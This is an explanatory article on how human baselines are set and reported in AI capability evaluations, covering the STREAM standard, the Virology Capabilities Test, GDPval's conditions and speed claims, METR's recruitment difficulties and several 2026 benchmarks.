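A developer can meet the minimum for reporting test conditions in one sentence, such as "Participants had eight hours and could use the internet but not AI tools." A reader couldn't tell from that sentence whether participants guessed, so the full-credit items on motivation and time spent matter too.

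A developer without a human baseline must explain why and offer another comparison. Acceptable reasons include cost, legal limits and evidence that models already far outscore experts. The comparison can be with another model, but STREAM warns that if each new model looks acceptable next to the previous one, readers may not notice how capable the models have all become.

STREAM covers only the quality of reporting. A developer who gave experts ten minutes for a two-hour problem could still earn full credit by disclosing the time limit.

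The standard also asks how the tester got the best out of the model, including the prompts, tools, surrounding software and number of attempts.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test contains questions about fixing laboratory protocols that have gone wrong. Developers use it to judge whether a model could help someone misuse biology. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) examines how OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind reported this and similar tests in spring 2025, before STREAM existed. All three researchers had helped write STREAM, and they invited the companies to dispute their assessments.

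None of the companies fully described how it had elicited its model's performance. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro also gave no expert scores. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores from other sources, Gemini scored higher than the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three.

For the virology test, though, the experts had taken a harder version than Gemini. They had to identify every correct statement in a list, while Gemini had to pick a single correct answer. Someone who judges each of five statements correctly 80% of the time, independently, will get all five right only 33% of the time (0.8⁵), so a person can know a good deal and still score low in that format.

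Scores for two OpenAI models suggest how large the effect is:

| | Pick one answer | Identify all correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 59% | 35% |
| o3 | 59% | 44% |

The two columns come from slightly different sets of questions, but the harder format seems to have lowered these models' scores by 15 to 24 points. If it would have lowered Gemini's score by about as much, the mismatch inflated Gemini's standing against the experts by a similar amount. The easier format also hid the difference between o1 and o3, so a reader of OpenAI's report could have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at this kind of virology.

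Such errors matter because a developer may treat a score below the experts' as evidence that a model is safe to release. Suppose well-prepared experts would score 60% and a model, at its best, 50%. If the experts hurry and score only 45%, the model looks more dangerous than it is, and the developer may add restrictions that hinder legitimate research. A different model might reach 65% with good prompts and a search tool. If the tester provides neither and the model scores 50%, the developer could release it, wrongly believing that experts score higher.

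Releasing a dangerous model is probably a worse mistake than restricting a safe one, since a company can lift a restriction later but can't recall a model whose weights people have downloaded. For a safety decision, the model should therefore get best-effort conditions even if the tester can't give the experts the same. Safeguards complicate this because a model that refuses to answer scores badly, while someone who bypasses the safeguards might get much better answers. STREAM therefore asks developers to state which safeguards were active and whether the testers tried to bypass them.

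### Official guidance

Official guidance from 2026 covers human baselines in less detail. *Best Practice*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the European Union), advises outside evaluators on tests that software can grade. It calls baselines such as human performance "beneficial" and recommends that they be statistically robust. Its advice on choosing a test and designing the procedure doesn't require people and models to work under the same conditions. Even a statistically robust baseline from a thousand people would be too low if they all had too little time.

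The guidance does address parity between models. Under it, evaluators should always score the models' outputs in the same way, but may give each model different prompts to see the best it can do. Evaluators could easily extend this distinction between matched and best-effort comparisons to people.

### GDPval against the checklist

GDPval is OpenAI's benchmark of office work. Its tasks come from 44 occupations and ask for things like a legal brief, an engineering drawing or a nursing care plan. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, had professionals compare models' work with a human expert's on 220 of these tasks. The paper describes its human baseline more fully than most:

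| | Professionals | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Who | At least 4 years' experience, 14 on average | Seven models from four companies |
| Instructions | Wrote the request themselves | Got the written request and couldn't ask questions |
| Files | Supplied them | Got the same files; about two-thirds of tasks had at least one |
| Time | 404 minutes on average, by their own estimate | About 4.5 minutes for GPT-5, going by the reported speed ratio |
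| Attempts | One piece of work per task | Three separate attempts, all graded |
| Effort | "Well compensated" | More reasoning improved the results |

OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) reports that the people who wrote the tasks also produced the human work. They knew what each request was meant to produce and often based it on a job they had done. Reviewers commented on each task about five times, and the writers revised it in response. Since a task included the expert's own work, the comments may have improved that work too.

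The professionals had these advantages, so a model's win is more informative than its loss. A fairer test would have a second professional do each task from the written request alone, which would also show how often one expert's work beats another's. At the paper's estimate of $361 of labour per task, this would cost about $80,000, plus grading.

The time figures are less reliable than they look. Experts reported their own hours, which other professionals checked. The average is given as 404 minutes, or 6.7 hours, but an appendix gives 9.5 hours for the same 220 tasks. By contrast, software recorded how long the graders took.

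Graders in the study by Patwardhan and colleagues didn't know which work was whose, but they could sometimes have guessed, because OpenAI's models used many em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Patwardhan's team left these clues in place to avoid altering the work, whereas Brodeur's team removed differences in style before doctors graded the diagnoses. In Patwardhan's study, two graders agreed with each other only 71% of the time.

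The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of the comparisons. With 220 tasks, the margin of error could be as large as seven points, so the figure alone doesn't rule out a true rate of 50%. Parity would be above 50%, because ties count in the model's favour. If two equally good workers tied 10% of the time, each would win 45% and have a win-or-tie rate of 55%.

Elicitation mattered here as well. A prompt that told GPT-5 to check its formatting, among other things, raised its win rate by about five points. The professionals had presumably already learned from experience to check theirs.

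### What the speed and cost figures omit

OpenAI announced that models could do these tasks about 100 times faster and cheaper than experts. OpenAI acknowledges that the comparison counts only the time and price of running the model. It leaves out the work of reading the result and redoing it if it isn't good enough.

The paper estimates what happens when a professional tries the model once, reviews its work and starts again by hand if necessary. If *H* is the time the task takes a person, *M* the model's time, *R* the review time and *w* the share of attempts good enough to use, the average time is

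*M + R + (1 − w)H*

For GPT-5, *H* is 404 minutes, *M* about 4.5, *R* 109 and *w* 39%. The total is 360 minutes, so the professional is 1.12 times as fast with the model as without it. GPT-5 alone was 90 times as fast as the unaided professional. Asking the model again after each failure until it succeeds would raise the professional's speedup to 1.39 times. With GPT-4o, which succeeded only 12.5% of the time, people would lose time by trying the model first.

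Review time also limits how much time better models can save. Even if GPT-5's work were always good enough, the professional would still need about 113 minutes per task and would be only 3.6 times as fast. Larger gains would require quicker reviews, or enough trust to skip some of them.

The calculation assumes that experts' work never needs review or correction, which makes the model look worse, and it leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes, which makes the model look better. When other experts re-examined GPT-5's losing entries, they rated about 3% of them catastrophic, meaning the work would have done serious harm if someone had used it.

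GDPval also leaves out the part of a job that comes before a clear request. GPT-5 did worse when the researchers cut the prompts to 42% of their original length by omitting details such as where to find the data. Nobody tested the professionals with the shortened prompts, and they could have asked a client for the missing details.

### Later results on office tasks

These scores date from September 2025, and much stronger models have since appeared. However, some newer GDPval scores measure something different. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis ranked Claude Opus 4.8 first with a score of 1890, which is a rating on its own scale rather than a win rate against experts.

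*Joules-to-GDP* (2026) still compares models with the human experts' work, but uses an AI model as the judge. The AI judge agreed with human experts on 23 of the 32 comparisons that both graded, or 72%. That is about as often as GDPval's human graders agreed with one another, though with so few comparisons the margin of error is around 16 points.

Models can look less capable when an organisation tests them on its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six current models on tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees.

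### People who no longer work without AI

People willing to work without AI are getting harder to find, which makes unaided performance harder to measure. METR's experiments on how much AI speeds up software developers require some work to be done without AI. Conffab's *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* quotes METR's explanation for changing the design: more developers were declining to take part because they "do not wish to work without AI".

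METR (2026) thinks its study is probably missing the most active users of AI. It had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which likely put off other developers. METR expects its estimate of the speed-up to be too low, since the developers who gain most from AI have the most reason not to take part.

The effect on an ordinary human baseline is harder to predict. People who still work without AI may be better practised at it than the rest of their profession, which would raise the baseline. But they may also include fewer of the people who adopted AI fastest, who could be unusually able, and this would lower it. A tester should report how many people refused and why.

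Some baseliners may also use AI without saying so, especially if they work at home and the tester lets them search the web. Suppose unaided people would score 60% and the model scores 80%. If a quarter of the people copy the model's answers, the human average rises to 65% and the model's lead shrinks from 20 points to 15.

*AppSci-Bench* has people and models build AI agents for a simulated business client. It avoids secret AI use by letting the people use Claude Code with Opus 4.8. Across the seven tasks, the people averaged 58% and Opus 4.8 working alone averaged 54%. The true gap may be wider, because the model's average covers only three successful builds per task and excludes any that failed, while the human average includes both attempts.

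The people were better at finding out what the client wanted. The simulated client revealed details only when asked, and the people uncovered 83% of the requirements, compared with 65% for Claude Opus 5, the best model. They typically went back to the client with questions more than 20 times as they worked, whereas the model tended to ask its questions first and then build. GDPval would not show this difference because its written requests are complete.

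An AI-assisted baseline depends on which version of the assistant people used. People working with a newer model would probably have scored higher, so comparing Opus 5 with people using Opus 4.8 would give Opus 5 an unfair advantage. Testers who allow AI have to name the version and repeat the baseline when a much better model comes out. An assisted baseline is still the relevant one for an employer whose staff all use AI.

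### What "human" means in each test

The same word can refer to very different people and scores:

| Test | Who the people are | What counts as the human result |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval | The professional who wrote the task | One finished piece of work |
| AppSci-Bench | Two people per task, using Opus 4.8 | Each attempt, and the average of the two |
| IdeaAMBIG | Researchers with machine learning experience | Their answers after adjudication |
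| ARC-AGI-3 | Members of the public who finished the level | The middle player's number of moves |
| Epoch AI's work tasks | Epoch AI's own employees | The standard expected of their work |

*IdeaAMBIG* (2026) tests whether people and models can spot gaps that would stop someone from carrying out a research plan. It gives both the same 100 plans, which avoids the mismatch Declerck and colleagues found in SuperGLUE. People were far better than the models at locating the gap, but they scored only 52 out of 100 on real plans and 65 on artificial ones. Because adjudication settles differences between answers, these human scores are closer to a panel's than to a single researcher's.

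On ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than the middle player on 96% of levels. This shows that it is more efficient than a typical successful member of the public. Beating the best player on each level would be harder.

### The cost of longer baselines

Better baselines cost more, and the cost rises with the length of the tasks. In AppSci-Bench, two people attempting the same task differed by 17 points on average, four times the overall gap between people and the model. That spread gives the human average of 58% a margin of error of about seven points. Reducing the margin to two points would take about 24 people per task instead of two. If each person used the full four hours, the work would take nearly 700 hours and cost about $34,000 at $50 an hour or $100,000 at $150.

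The same precision would cost ten times as much for tasks that take a working week. Paying participants less saves money, but METR's experience suggests that it changes who takes part. Using fewer people widens the margin of error. Testers can also ask experts to estimate how long a task takes, as METR did for many of its long tasks, but the baseline then relies on judgement instead of measured times.

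Grading can take even more time than the human work. GDPval had three graders assess each of a model's three attempts at 220 tasks. These 1,980 comparisons took over an hour each on average, or some 2,000 hours for one model, while the experts needed about 1,500 hours to do all the tasks. Testers can reuse the experts' work for every later model but must repeat the grading each time, which helps explain why they turn to AI judges.

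Testers can make human baselines less expensive without losing much rigour. They can run the baseline on a random sample of tasks, if they compare the model with people on that same sample. They can reuse existing work done under known conditions, such as forecasts made before an event or diagnoses of real patients. They can also spend more on comparisons that will influence whether a model is released or bought than on those that only rank models.

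The tester already knows how long people had, what they could use and how much they earned, and can report all of it in a paragraph, so expense doesn't justify leaving these conditions out.
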